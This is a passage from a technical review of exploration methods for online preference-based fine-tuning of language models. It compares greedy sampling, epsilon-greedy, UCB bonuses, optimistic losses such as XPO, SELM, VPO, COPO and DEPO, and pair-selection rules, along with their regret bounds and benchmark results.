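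Poor coverage still hurts under a KL penalty, at least when the dataset is fixed. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that the unavoidable worst-case loss grows as the data cover the best policy less well. When the data come from the reference policy, this coverage factor can approach e^η. A loop that keeps collecting data can improve its coverage as the policy improves, which is how KL-UCB avoids the exponential factor.

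### A correct reward model and exact training

The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the N candidates. If judges care about accuracy and the reward model can't represent it, more labels won't eliminate the error. An average squared error that levels off at 0.01 could produce as much as 0.01η of regret per query indefinitely, and total regret would then grow in proportion to T. KL-UCB relies on the same assumption, so this is no reason to prefer either method, but it does affect how far to trust either theorem when the reward model is a neural network with a frozen base.

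Step 4 idealises more heavily for greedy sampling, because it requires the exact best policy for the estimated reward, which gradient training only approximates. If training overshoots and the policy almost stops writing some kind of response, the lower limit of e^(−η) no longer holds. KL-penalised training can collapse in this way when the optimiser runs too long or the penalty is badly set. The response from the reference policy is then the only protection, since it doesn't depend on how training went.

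### Penalties other than KL

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic rate to a family of penalties that average f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy, for a convex function f. The usual KL penalty is the case f(x) = x ln x. The first of the paper's two methods adds a bonus, much like KL-UCB, and draws the second response from the previous policy. Its regret is of order η · C · d · log(N T / δ). The factor C is 1 for KL, below 1 when the penalty adds a squared term (x − 1)² to KL, and at least 1 for the forward KL divergence, which reverses the roles of the two policies.

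The second method samples more often where a small error in the estimated reward would change the policy most, without adding a bonus. Its final loss falls as 1/T in the limit of many labels. Under the usual KL penalty, a response's probability is an exponential function of its reward, and the derivative of an exponential is proportional to the exponential. The policy's sensitivity to an error is therefore proportional to the probability it already gives the response, so sampling by sensitivity is the same as sampling from the policy. This helps explain why greedy sampling works so well with a KL penalty.

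With the added squared term, sampling by sensitivity differs from sampling from the trained policy. Suppose that the reference policy writes two responses equally often, and that training has multiplied the first one's probability by 10 and divided the second one's by 10. The trained policy writes the first 100 times as often as the second, but sampling by sensitivity picks it less than 6 times as often. The full method goes further by comparing, in at least half of queries, a response from sampling tilted towards high estimated rewards with one from sampling tilted towards low ones.

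These guarantees cover the two new methods but not greedy sampling. In simulations with ten options and a 25-dimensional reward model, greedy sampling was competitive, and the sensitivity method did better than the bonus method. The theory leaves out penalties such as total variation, which can push a response's probability to zero, after which a greedy policy would never generate that response again.

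### The simulation with six responses

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on a small artificial problem. Each prompt was a random list of five numbers between 0 and 1, and each of the six fixed responses was also a list of five numbers. A 5 × 5 table of weights determined the reward for each prompt and response pair, so the learner had to estimate 25 weights from Bradley-Terry labels. They set η = 1 and compared bonus weights of 0 (greedy sampling), 0.3 and 0.5, averaging five runs of each. The second response always came from the reference policy.

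Regret grew at a similar rate in all three cases, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret than the two versions with a bonus. Wu and colleagues interpret the similar growth as support for the logarithmic rate, and the small difference as a sign of greedy sampling's worse constant. In a second test, with general preferences, the proper optimistic method was too hard to compute, so they replaced the bonus with a tournament among several responses from the current policy. The results were again close. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3.

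These tests favour greedy sampling. The same six responses recur throughout, whereas a language model rarely writes the same response twice. The learner's reward model had exactly the right form, and the learner could compute the best policy directly. The largest η was 3, where e^η is about 20, so the tests don't reach the weak penalties for which theory favours a bonus. As described, though, the simulated rewards aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1. The best and worst of the six would typically differ by about 2, so the penalty was somewhat weaker than it would be at the same η with rewards in that range. The tests also didn't include any version of epsilon-greedy.

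### Setting ε or c to zero

In this setting, c = 0 is a reasonable choice when the penalty is strong and the collector samples from the policy itself. It is much less safe when the collector labels the top two responses in a candidate pool, because the bounded ratio then does not protect C, however strong the penalty on the trained model.

The two kinds of greedy sampling differ more from each other than either does from epsilon-greedy. At η = 10, the method of Wu and colleagues compares C with a different response in 28% of queries, nearly always because the reference policy wrote C as the second response. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 includes C in only 5% of queries. The drawback of Wu and colleagues' method is that D also appears in a quarter of its queries.

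Half of this method's responses already come from the reference policy, so adding 10% random pairs would change little. Removing the reference response would matter more. If both responses came from the current policy, C would be compared with a different response in 11% of queries at η = 10 and in about 1% at η = 20. With numerical rewards, Wang and colleagues need only one response from the current policy, which suggests that the policy's own randomness can be enough when η is small.

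A collector with a candidate pool sampled from the reference policy can copy the method closely by picking the first response with probability proportional to e^(η × estimated reward) and the second uniformly at random. Picking the second response at random in only a fraction ε of queries, and picking both by estimated reward in the rest, would use fewer labels on responses like D. The collector would then have to choose ε, and none of these theorems establishes how low it can be for a given η.

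## Optimism written into the training objective

A UCB bonus only helps choose among responses that the policy has already written, so it can't find a good response that is missing from the candidate pool. Other methods apply optimism earlier, by adding a term to the training loss that encourages the policy to write more of the kinds of responses that have few labels. The developer doesn't have to score candidates before labelling, and most of these methods never calculate a standard error.

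### From the best achievable value to one extra term

Ordinary training looks for the reward function r that best fits the labels. The optimistic version also favours reward functions under which a very good policy is possible. It chooses r to maximise

fit to the labels + α · V(r), with V(r) = max over π of { E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

V(r) is the best value of the usual penalised objective if r were correct, and α sets the strength of the optimism. If two reward functions fit the labels equally well, training selects the one with the higher V(r). The policy trained on that reward function then generates responses it scores highly, and new labels confirm or refute those scores.

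As written, this is awkward to compute, because every candidate r needs its own best policy. The formula behind DPO removes the inner maximisation. For a single prompt, the best policy under r satisfies

V(r) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

for every response y. Because the right-hand side is the same for every response, we can average it over any distribution, including the reference policy:

V(r) = E_ref[r(y)] − β E_ref[log π(y)] + a constant.

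The labels don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so we can set the reference policy's average reward to zero, and the first term disappears. Writing the fit to the labels in terms of the policy gives the DPO loss. The whole problem becomes

minimise DPO loss + αβ · E_ref[log π(y)].

The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy generates. This is optimistic because a high V(r) means that, under the reward r, some response is much better than a typical reference response, and a policy that favors that response moves away from the reference policy.

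*Exploratory Preference Optimization* adds optimism to DPO with a one-line change and calls the result XPO. Each pair consists of one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The extra term in the objective is α times the sum of log π over the reference responses collected so far. With α = 0, XPO is the greedy sampling of Wu and colleagues, trained by DPO.

### What the extra term does to the four responses

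The formula contains no standard error, so it isn't obvious why uncertain responses should benefit. If the estimated reward of y rises slightly, V(r) rises π(y) times as much, and keeping the reference average at zero takes back π_ref(y) times as much. The extra term therefore raises the estimate for responses that the policy writes more often than the reference policy does, and lowers it for the rest. How far an estimate moves depends on how firmly the labels hold it in place. For small α, the shift is about

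α · (π(y) − π_ref(y)) · (standard error)².

With β = 1 and a reference policy that generates each of the four responses A to D 25% of the time, the policy would generate C 32% of the time if C's estimated reward were 0.9. The term would then raise C's estimate by 0.024α but A's by only 0.001α. These increases depend on the square of the uncertainty.

But C's estimate is 0.5, which gives it a probability of 24%, just below the reference policy's 25%. The term therefore lowers C's estimate slightly, by 0.005α, while UCB with c = 1.5 adds 0.9. The term raises a response's estimate only if that estimate exceeds V(r), which is 0.55 in this example. When β falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.87, and the term raises only A's estimate. Small steps therefore favour uncertain responses only if they already look better than most.

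V(r) is convex, so a large increase in C's estimate can improve the objective even when a small one doesn't. XPO's guarantee assumes that training finds the best solution overall, even if reaching it requires such a jump. However, gradient training moves in small steps, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* states that the problem is non-convex and probably gets harder to solve as β shrinks. A language model also can't change one response's reward without affecting others, so these figures indicate the direction of change but not its exact size.

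### How SELM and VPO differ

Two other methods from 2024 use nearly the same term. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2024) introduces SELM. The derivation starts from the highest reward of any single response, then adds the KL penalty and subtracts the average reward of reference responses, which leads to the loss above. Li and Yan (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) instead measures reward relative to a fixed "calibration" policy. Its derivation is the same, except that the average in the last term is over the calibration policy.

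| Method | Responses that the extra term makes less likely | Pair used for training |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | those of a fixed reference policy | one from the current policy, one from the reference policy |
| SELM | those of the latest model, which becomes the new reference policy each round | the best and worst of one new response and two from an existing dataset |
| VPO | those of the calibration policy (in practice, rejected responses) | two from the current policy |

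SELM updates its reference model each round, so in the third round its optimism term pushes the policy away from what the second-round model wrote. XPO's term keeps pushing the policy away from the original model.

### XPO's guarantee and its 2024 results

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* first proves that sampling from the policy alone can fail. With only two responses and β below 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the best value for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, but only 260 at β = 0.02 and 6 at β = 0.05, so the problem is severe only when the penalty is very weak.

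After T labels, XPO's loss is of order e^(2R) · √(C/T), where R is the highest possible reward, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the range of rewards. The coverability C measures how well one ideal distribution could cover every policy that training might produce. It never exceeds the number of possible responses and doesn't depend on whether the reference policy is such a distribution. The loss no longer includes the factor e^(1/β), but e^(2R) is 7.4 when R = 1 and 22,026 when R = 5.

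The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, and a preference model as judge. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0. After three rounds, XPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for the baseline and 9.1% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, XPO scored 27.2 and the baseline 24.9. A model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO generated, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. According to the paper, a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead over the baseline.

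Three rounds also give the optimism term few chances to affect exploration. The first round's responses come from the starting model, before any optimistic training, and the third round's training happens after the last label, so the term can change which responses get labeled only in rounds two and three. After round one, when both methods had trained on data collected in the same way, XPO trailed 22.1% to 23.3%.

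SELM's headline gains are even weaker evidence of optimism's effect. SELM raised the win rates of two models on AlpacaEval 2 by 16.2 and 11.8 points, but those gains are over the starting models, so they include everything online training contributes. Zhang and colleagues also report that SELM beat iterative DPO in direct comparisons.

### A bonus that cancels itself

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these terms is wrong. Their proof for the KL penalty is short. The maximum in V(r) has the closed form

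V(r) = β log E_ref[e^(r(y)/β)].

If we replace r with the reward implied by the policy, β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], the exponential becomes π(y) / π_ref(y). Its average over the reference policy is the sum of π(y) over all responses, which is 1, so V(r) = β log 1 = 0 for every policy. Because the bonus is always zero, training with it gives the same policies as training without it.

The apparent contradiction with the earlier derivation comes from a different choice of zero point for the reward. The implied reward leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt, and under a KL penalty that term is V(r). XPO's extra term remains only because the derivation fixed the reference policy's average reward at zero. Li and colleagues accept that the losses used in practice are effective. They note that SELM subtracts the reference policy's average reward, which leaves −E_ref[log π(y)] after the other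 terms cancel. SELM's derivation includes this subtraction before the substitution, so the proof refutes the simple motivating formula but not the loss.

Li and colleagues have a stronger case when the penalty isn't the usual KL. For a penalty that averages f(u) over the reference policy, with u = π(y) / π_ref(y), the same substitution turns the bonus into

β E_ref[u f′(u) − f(u)].

For the usual KL penalty, f(u) = u ln u, and the bracket is u, whose average is always 1, so the bonus has no effect. For the forward KL divergence, f(u) = −ln u, and the bonus becomes E_ref[ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))] apart from constants, which is XPO's extra term with the opposite sign. This expression is highest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. The paper's abstract describes such a push in both cases, but the algebra supports it only for the forward KL divergence.

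The proposed correction, the General Exploratory Bonus, keeps the form u f′(u) − f(u) but lets the designer choose u. If u depends only on π(y), it must decrease as π(y) rises and stay above a minimum. With a KL penalty, the bonus is then E_ref[u], and the options for u include −π(y), 1/π(y) and −log π(y), ignoring constants. Each option mainly lowers the probability of responses that are common under the reference model, which shifts probability towards rare ones. The last option gives the term used in XPO and SELM, so the framework supports those losses but contradicts the original argument for them. The first two options are hard to use on long texts unless the implementation rescales them. A response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 10^(−60), so −π(y) is practically zero and 1/π(y) is about 10^60.

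Li and colleagues tested three versions on two models, Mistral-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and a reward model as judge. The table shows win rates against the starting model after three rounds with a KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
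| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The new bonus beat plain DPO on both models, which none of the three earlier methods did. The gain was at most 2.6 points, and Li and colleagues had picked the best of several bonus weights. Models trained with the bonus gave responses that were less probable under the reference policy, as intended, but barely more varied, as measured by a count of distinct word sequences.

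Li and colleagues got a clearer result in a harder test. They kept only the 12,000 maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, so that correct answers were rare under the reference policy, which is the setting in which exploration should help most. Averaged over three benchmarks, at least one of sixteen attempts was correct on 56.9% of problems for DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% for the new bonus. The test didn't include XPO, SELM or VPO, so it doesn't show whether the new choices of u are better than −log π(y).

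### COPO: counting what earlier rounds covered

All these bonuses use the reference policy as a proxy for what the labels have covered, so a kind of response that is rare under that policy still counts as unexplored even after it has received a thousand labels. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces COPO, which instead estimates coverage by counting what previous rounds produced.

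They begin with the usual UCB bonus for rewards that are linear in features. Then they suppose that every prompt and response pair has a feature of its own. The data matrix becomes a table of counts, and the uncertainty of a response that appears N times is 1/√(N + λ). With λ = 1, this is 1 for a new response, 0.5 after three appearances and 0.1 after ninety-nine. COPO's training objective is

maximise −DPO loss + α · E_π[1/√(N(y) + λ)].

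The average is over the policy's own responses, so the policy can increase it by generating responses with low counts. The count formula equals the UCB term only if the policy always generates the same response, though Bai and colleagues present the two as equal. If the policy splits its probability evenly between two new responses, the UCB term is 0.71 and the count formula gives 1. The count formula is therefore more optimistic than the bonus their √T regret bound covers.

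Exact counts don't help with text because almost every response is new, so COPO estimates them. Each time a response appears in the data, the method draws a list of random values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and trains a small network to predict the list from the language model's last hidden state. The best prediction for a response that appeared m times is the average of its m lists. The values in this average shrink towards zero as m grows, and their expected square is 1/m, so a response that appeared four times gives a squared output of about 0.25 and a bonus of 0.5. Similar responses have similar hidden states, so they share a count.

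A response's count in COPO measures how often it has appeared, which can be high even when its quality is still uncertain. COPO treats every appearance alike, although two nearly equal responses need many labels to separate and a lopsided comparison may need only one. Bai and colleagues trained Zephyr and Llama 3 models in rounds like SELM's, using a scoring model to judge the responses. They report that COPO did better than several strong online baselines on instruction-following and academic benchmarks.

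### DEPO: a bonus from past comparisons

DEPO, from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, returns to pairs. Its uncertainty b is the one that UCB uses for a pair, computed from the features of all past comparisons. The features are the average of a frozen model's last-layer states, compressed to 512 numbers. DEPO then rewards the policy for

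σ( β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log [π(y′) / π_ref(y′)] + b ),

an optimistic estimate of the chance that the policy's response y beats a second response y′.

Averaging this over new responses at each step is slow, so the practical version uses past pairs and keeps only the part with y′. On past pairs, b is a fixed number, so the policy can't increase it by writing different responses, and b changes only how strongly each pair affects the policy. When y′ is as likely as under the reference policy, this effect is proportional to 0.25 for b = 0 and 0.105 for b = 2. With the minus sign in the formula above, training lowers the probability of uncertain responses less than that of familiar ones, which is sensible. The practical objective is printed with a plus sign, which may be a misprint, since it would raise the probability of uncertain responses less than that of familiar ones.

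The effect is small in either case because the chosen settings scale b to a typical value of 0.02, which changes the pull of a typical pair by at most 2%.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback prompts for three rounds, with a reward model as judge. All methods started from the same model and used the same judge and way of drawing pairs. POPO is a related method that uses DEPO's bonus with b = 0. The first two result columns are win rates in percent according to the training judge, and the third is the AlpacaEval 2 score, which uses a different judge.

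| Method | Prompts like those in training | General prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.5 | 36.1 ± 0.6 |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 0.4 | 38.2 ± 0.7 |
| POPO | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, and every optimistic method beat plain DPO. DEPO's pairs also covered more directions in feature space than the other methods' pairs, which supports the idea that it collects more varied comparisons. On programming problems, where the labels came from test results, DEPO led XPO by about 4 points on easy and medium problems and 0.3 on hard ones. However, it is unclear how much of DEPO's lead over POPO comes from the uncertainty estimate, because b is so small.

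These leads depend on tuning α. DEPO's win rates fell to 72.4% and 89.6% when α was twice its best value, and to 72.2% and 90.2% when α was a tenth of its best value. Both settings did worse than plain DPO, which has no bonus.

DEPO's regret bound is also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues say that diverse comparisons improve the exploration term from order d√T to √(dT/γ), where d is the number of features and γ is the least variation in any direction. But they also assume that feature differences have a length of at most 1, so the variations in all d directions add up to at most 1. This means γ can't exceed 1/d, so √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

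### Comparisons that miss the uncertain gap

An optimistic policy helps only if the labels can be used to check what it is optimistic about. Li and Yan prove that the earlier methods can fail to collect such labels, giving one example for how VPO samples pairs and another for how XPO and SELM do.

In the first example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have 0. The reference policy writes all three equally often, and the calibration policy writes the good one more than half the time. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so there is a 4/9 chance that the first pair leaves out the good one. The label then gives no information about the good response, and the optimism term pushes its reward down. This term raises the rewards of responses that the policy writes more often than the calibration policy does, and V(r) is highest when the good response gets the lowest possible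 reward. The next policy almost never writes the good response, so later pairs compare the two bad ones.

With probability at least 16%, the policy's value stays at least 0.5 below the best value for ½ · e^(R/β) rounds, where R is the highest reward the learner allows. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The result holds for every α, but it requires a calibration policy that favours the best response. VPO's practical version instead uses rejected responses, which tend to be poor.

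One remedy is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, but this can fail to identify the best response. Li and Yan interpret XPO and SELM as taking this approach, with the reference policy as the calibration policy. In their second example, the reference policy nearly always writes a poor response with a reward of 0, while two better responses have rewards of R and R − 2. Almost every pair therefore compares one of the better responses with the poor one. If R = 8, each beats the poor one at least 99.7% of the time, so the labels don't show which of the two is better. The training procedure gives both the highest reward, and the policy writes them equally often.

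Suppose the reference policy writes each of the better responses once in 1,000 draws. Li and Yan's theorem then gives at least a 1 in 64 chance that the policy stays 0.01 or more below the best value from the second round to the thousandth. The probability and the gap are both small, but the mechanism is plausible in practice because a model that has improved a lot will beat its starting point nearly every time. An experiment with DEPO is consistent with this. After three rounds, pairs from the current policy gave an average reward of 0.21 and a win rate of 92.5%, compared with −2.63 and 91.7% for pairs with one response from the previous policy and one from the reference policy. The second setup also replaced the current policy with an older one for the first response, so the reference policy may not explain the whole difference.

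Li and Yan's own method lets the calibration policy move. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge which is better.
3. Fit a reward function to all labels plus α_t · V(r), with reward measured relative to the current policy's average.
4. Make the next policy the best one for this reward function under the KL penalty.

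The next policy favours responses whose advantage over the current policy is large or uncertain. Step 1 then compares these two policies. As both improve, the paired responses stay competitive with each other.

The regret of this method is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the strength of the KL penalty in the training objective. Bradley-Terry fixes the scale of rewards, so the value of β in the exponent is meaningful. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 10, so regret grows faster with a stronger penalty. In the greedy theory of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, regret is logarithmic, with the best constants when the penalty is strong.

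The rate is slower, but no factor grows exponentially with R or 1/β, provided that the reference policy doesn't give almost zero probability to responses that people strongly prefer. This result suggests that the exponential factor in R comes partly from how methods choose pairs, although *Exploratory Preference Optimization* called it an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate than √T, and they leave open whether theirs is the best possible.

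The guarantee covers a fixed set of responses to a single prompt, and the paper reports no experiments. One part of the bound is proportional to the square of the number of responses. With sixteen responses and all constants set to 1, the bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 900,000 labels.

### Random responses or an optimistic loss

None of these experiments included epsilon-greedy, so this comparison is based on how the methods work. The main advantage of an optimistic loss is that it can change what the policy writes. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of excellent response once in 100,000 draws. If a collector draws 10% of pairs from the reference policy, those pairs would include it about once in 500,000 queries. If optimism raises its estimated reward by 0.5 at β = 0.1, the policy writes it about 148 times as often, and it would appear around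 38 times among 25,600 responses. This only works if the model can predict from labels on similar responses that this one is promising, because the loss can't single out a response about which the model has no information.

Mixing in random responses guarantees an exploration rate that doesn't depend on α, the reward estimates or whether training found the optimum. The loss doesn't guarantee this. If C did badly in the early labels by chance, random draws from a fixed source still include it at the same rate, whereas the extra term in XPO can push the estimate for C down further.

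Epsilon-greedy affects only which response pairs get labeled, and the final training run can ignore how they were chosen. An optimistic loss makes the final policy favor less-tested responses, which users would then receive. A simple precaution is to train the released model on the same labels with the optimism term turned off (α = 0).

A more serious risk is that lowering the probability of reference responses doesn't determine which responses gain it. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can make both less likely without raising the loss and shift probability to texts that no judge has seen. Those texts may be gibberish, which random responses from the reference policy rarely are, even when they are dull or wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELM, observe that DPO already tends to shift probability this way. They argue that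 their term reduces the problem because it acts most strongly on responses with low implied reward. Li and colleagues guard against it more directly by applying their bonus only to rejected responses, so that preferred ones can keep gaining probability.

A collector can combine an optimistic loss, which encourages the model to write new kinds of responses, with a small ε, which keeps some pairs independent of the model's estimates. XPO would gain little from random pairs, for the same reason that Wu and colleagues' greedy sampling gains little from them. But VPO and, by default, DEPO draw both responses from the current policy, so a small share of reference responses would protect them against the failure in Li and Yan's first example. With ε = 0.1, about 5.6% of all pairs would be random pairs that include the good response, so that response would probably appear within the first few dozen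 labels.

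## Choosing the second response: close contests or large gaps

Epsilon-greedy and UCB come from problems with one choice per round, so they don't determine which second response to compare with the one they favour. So far, the collector has taken the two highest totals, which are A and B under greedy sampling and C and A under UCB with c = 1.5. But a collector can also use the same estimates and bonuses to choose a pair that is close in quality or one with a large gap. When Melikidze and colleagues compared rules of both kinds, the average gain in the trained model ranged from 0.016 to 0.127.

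### Five rules and the four responses

With c = 1.5, A's reward plausibly lies between 0.85 and 1.15, B's between 0.65 and 0.95, C's between −0.40 and 1.40, and D's between −1.15 and −0.85. As in *RewardUQ*, pairing one response's upper bound with the other's lower bound gives a range for each win probability. B's reward minus C's lies between 0.65 − 1.40 = −0.75 and 0.95 − (−0.40) = 1.35, so B's chance of beating C is between 32% and 79%.

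| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible chance that the first wins | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 48% to 62% | 15 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 37% to 82% | 46 |
| B over C | 0.3 | 32% to 79% | 47 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 61% to 93% | 32 |
| B over D | 1.8 | 82% to 89% | 7 |
| A over D | 2.0 | 85% to 91% | 6 |

InfoMax selects the pair with the widest range, B and C, narrowly ahead of A and C. The rule comes from *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020). There it applied only to options that might still be the best, so it could not have picked D. Melikidze and colleagues apply it to the whole pool. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use a related rule based on the variance of the predicted outcome.

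DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible win probability. Here that pair is C and D, where C's plausible chance of beating D is σ(1.40 + 1.15) = 93%, compared with 91% for A over D. In practice, the rule pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound. If c is below 1, A has the highest upper bound, so the rule picks A and D instead.

MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst case. A's worst case is a 37% chance of beating C, while B's worst case is 32%, so it picks A. It then pairs A with C, the opponent in that worst case, which gives the same pair as UCB.

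The last two rules use random draws between the lower and upper bounds. Double Thompson sampling pairs the best response from one draw with the best from another. It compares A with C in about 83% of queries. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response from one draw with the worst from another. D is always the worst here, and it is paired with A 74% of the time, C 22% and B 4%.

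Any pair that includes C improves the estimate of C's reward. By the same calculation as before, one label adds 0.235 to the inverse of C's squared standard error when the opponent is A, 0.244 when it is B and 0.149 when it is D. DeltaUCB, which pairs C with D, therefore learns about C at roughly 60% of the rate of InfoMax, which pairs C with B. The two methods differ more in the training examples they produce, because InfoMax's pair contains two decent responses in an uncertain order, while DeltaUCB's contains a decent response and a bad one.

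### Why close contests need fewer labels

Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 4, and the collector compares each of them with a poor response whose reward is 0. They win with probabilities of 0.993 and 0.982, which differ by only 0.0113. To make that difference two standard errors wide, the collector needs

4 × (0.00665 + 0.01766) / 0.0113² ≈ 760

labels on each response, where the numbers in brackets are p(1 − p) for the two contests. In a head-to-head comparison, the better response wins 73% of the time, and the same standard takes 4 × 0.197 / 0.231² ≈ 15 labels in total. If the rewards were 8 and 7, comparing each with the poor response would take about 15,000 labels per response, but the head-to-head comparison would still take 15.

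*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factors in earlier guarantees to this problem. An error in a predicted win probability p corresponds to an error in reward about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. If the second response always comes from the reference policy, as in Li and Yan's second example, this multiplier grows as the trained policy improves.

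Their method, SE-POPO, replaces the source of the second response at intervals:

1. Use the reference policy as the first sampler, the source of second responses.
2. For T labels, compare responses from the policy in training with responses from the sampler.
3. Make the resulting policy the new sampler and start training again from the reference policy.
4. Repeat this for about as many intervals as the range of rewards, R, so five intervals if R = 5.

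A poor sampler is still useful for one interval. The policy learns to beat it nearly every time, which it can do only if its own responses are better by at least some constant amount. After enough intervals, the sampler is good enough to make its contests with the policy close, and win probabilities again reflect differences in reward.

The guarantee requires on the order of d · R⁷ / τ² labels, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and τ is the tolerated loss. For R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while XPO's guarantee implies a factor of e^(4R), or about 485 million. Both factors are too large for planning a label budget, but R⁷ grows much more slowly. The theorem assumes that win probabilities, not rewards, are linear in the features, and that the KL penalty weakens as T grows. It covers the final policy rather than cumulative regret, so it doesn't directly contradict Li and Yan's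 conjecture that avoiding exponential factors requires cumulative regret to grow faster than √T.

Within each interval, SE-POPO uses an optimism term that favours reward functions under which the policy would often beat the sampler. The procedure for one interval is POPO, which Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline for DEPO. When Chen and colleagues tested the full method on AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO scored 1.9 points higher than XPO and 4.0 points higher than DPO. The scores for the three methods were the same as those of POPO, XPO and DPO in the DEPO comparison. With the training judge and prompts like those in training, SE-POPO led XPO by only 0.3 points and DPO by only 1.0.

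Another test in the paper used plain DPO and changed only the source of the second response. The model beat its starting point on 87.0% of prompts after two rounds and 91.2% after three when both responses came from the latest policy, compared with 86.8% and 89.4% when the second response came from the reference policy. The difference is small, but it fits the argument that comparisons with a weak opponent become less useful as the policy improves. The paper reports higher average rewards in the third round with the reference policy, but these numbers contradict its discussion and appear to be swapped.

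### Small predicted margins

Close contests also worked better in an earlier experiment, where the model's own predictions determined which contests were close. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already received some preference training. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which gives 28 pairs, and a reward model supplied the labels. Choosing the pair with the smallest gap in implied DPO reward worked better than choosing a random pair, and choosing the pair with the largest gap worked worse than random.

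They also ran three rounds with 5,000 labels each. Choosing pairs with small margins kept improving the model, while choosing random pairs helped for a round or two before performance fell. But in this test the small-margin rule also chose which half of the prompts to label, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pairs.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) attributes the advantage of small gaps to larger DPO updates. The update has a weight of 0.5 when the policy predicts no gap and 0.12 when it correctly predicts a gap of 2. But this requires the label to agree with the prediction, since a predicted gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 if the judge prefers the response the policy ranked lower. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier method chose large margins because they can produce large updates when training starts from a base model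 with very few labels. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that combines both ideas by first filtering by uncertainty and then taking the largest margin.

A large predicted margin also doesn't guarantee a large true gap. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model predicted the winner correctly for 63% of its largest-margin pairs and 55% of its smallest-margin pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, a 63% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of only about 0.5. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about pairs with large true gaps.

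### Large gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues tested such pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback, a system for building preference datasets. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, wrote each pool of responses. Each rule chose one pair for each of about 60,000 prompts. A judge model scored every response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average in each pair was labeled as preferred.

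They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's labels with three losses: DPO; IPO, which maximises the win rate against a fixed policy; and SimPO, which adjusts the implied reward for response length. These columns give the average gain on four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, AlpacaEval 2 and tests of maths, instruction following and truthfulness. The last column gives the gain of a separately trained reward model on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model recognises the better response.

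| Rule | Mean gap in judge's score | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.230 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 | 0.339 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.312 |

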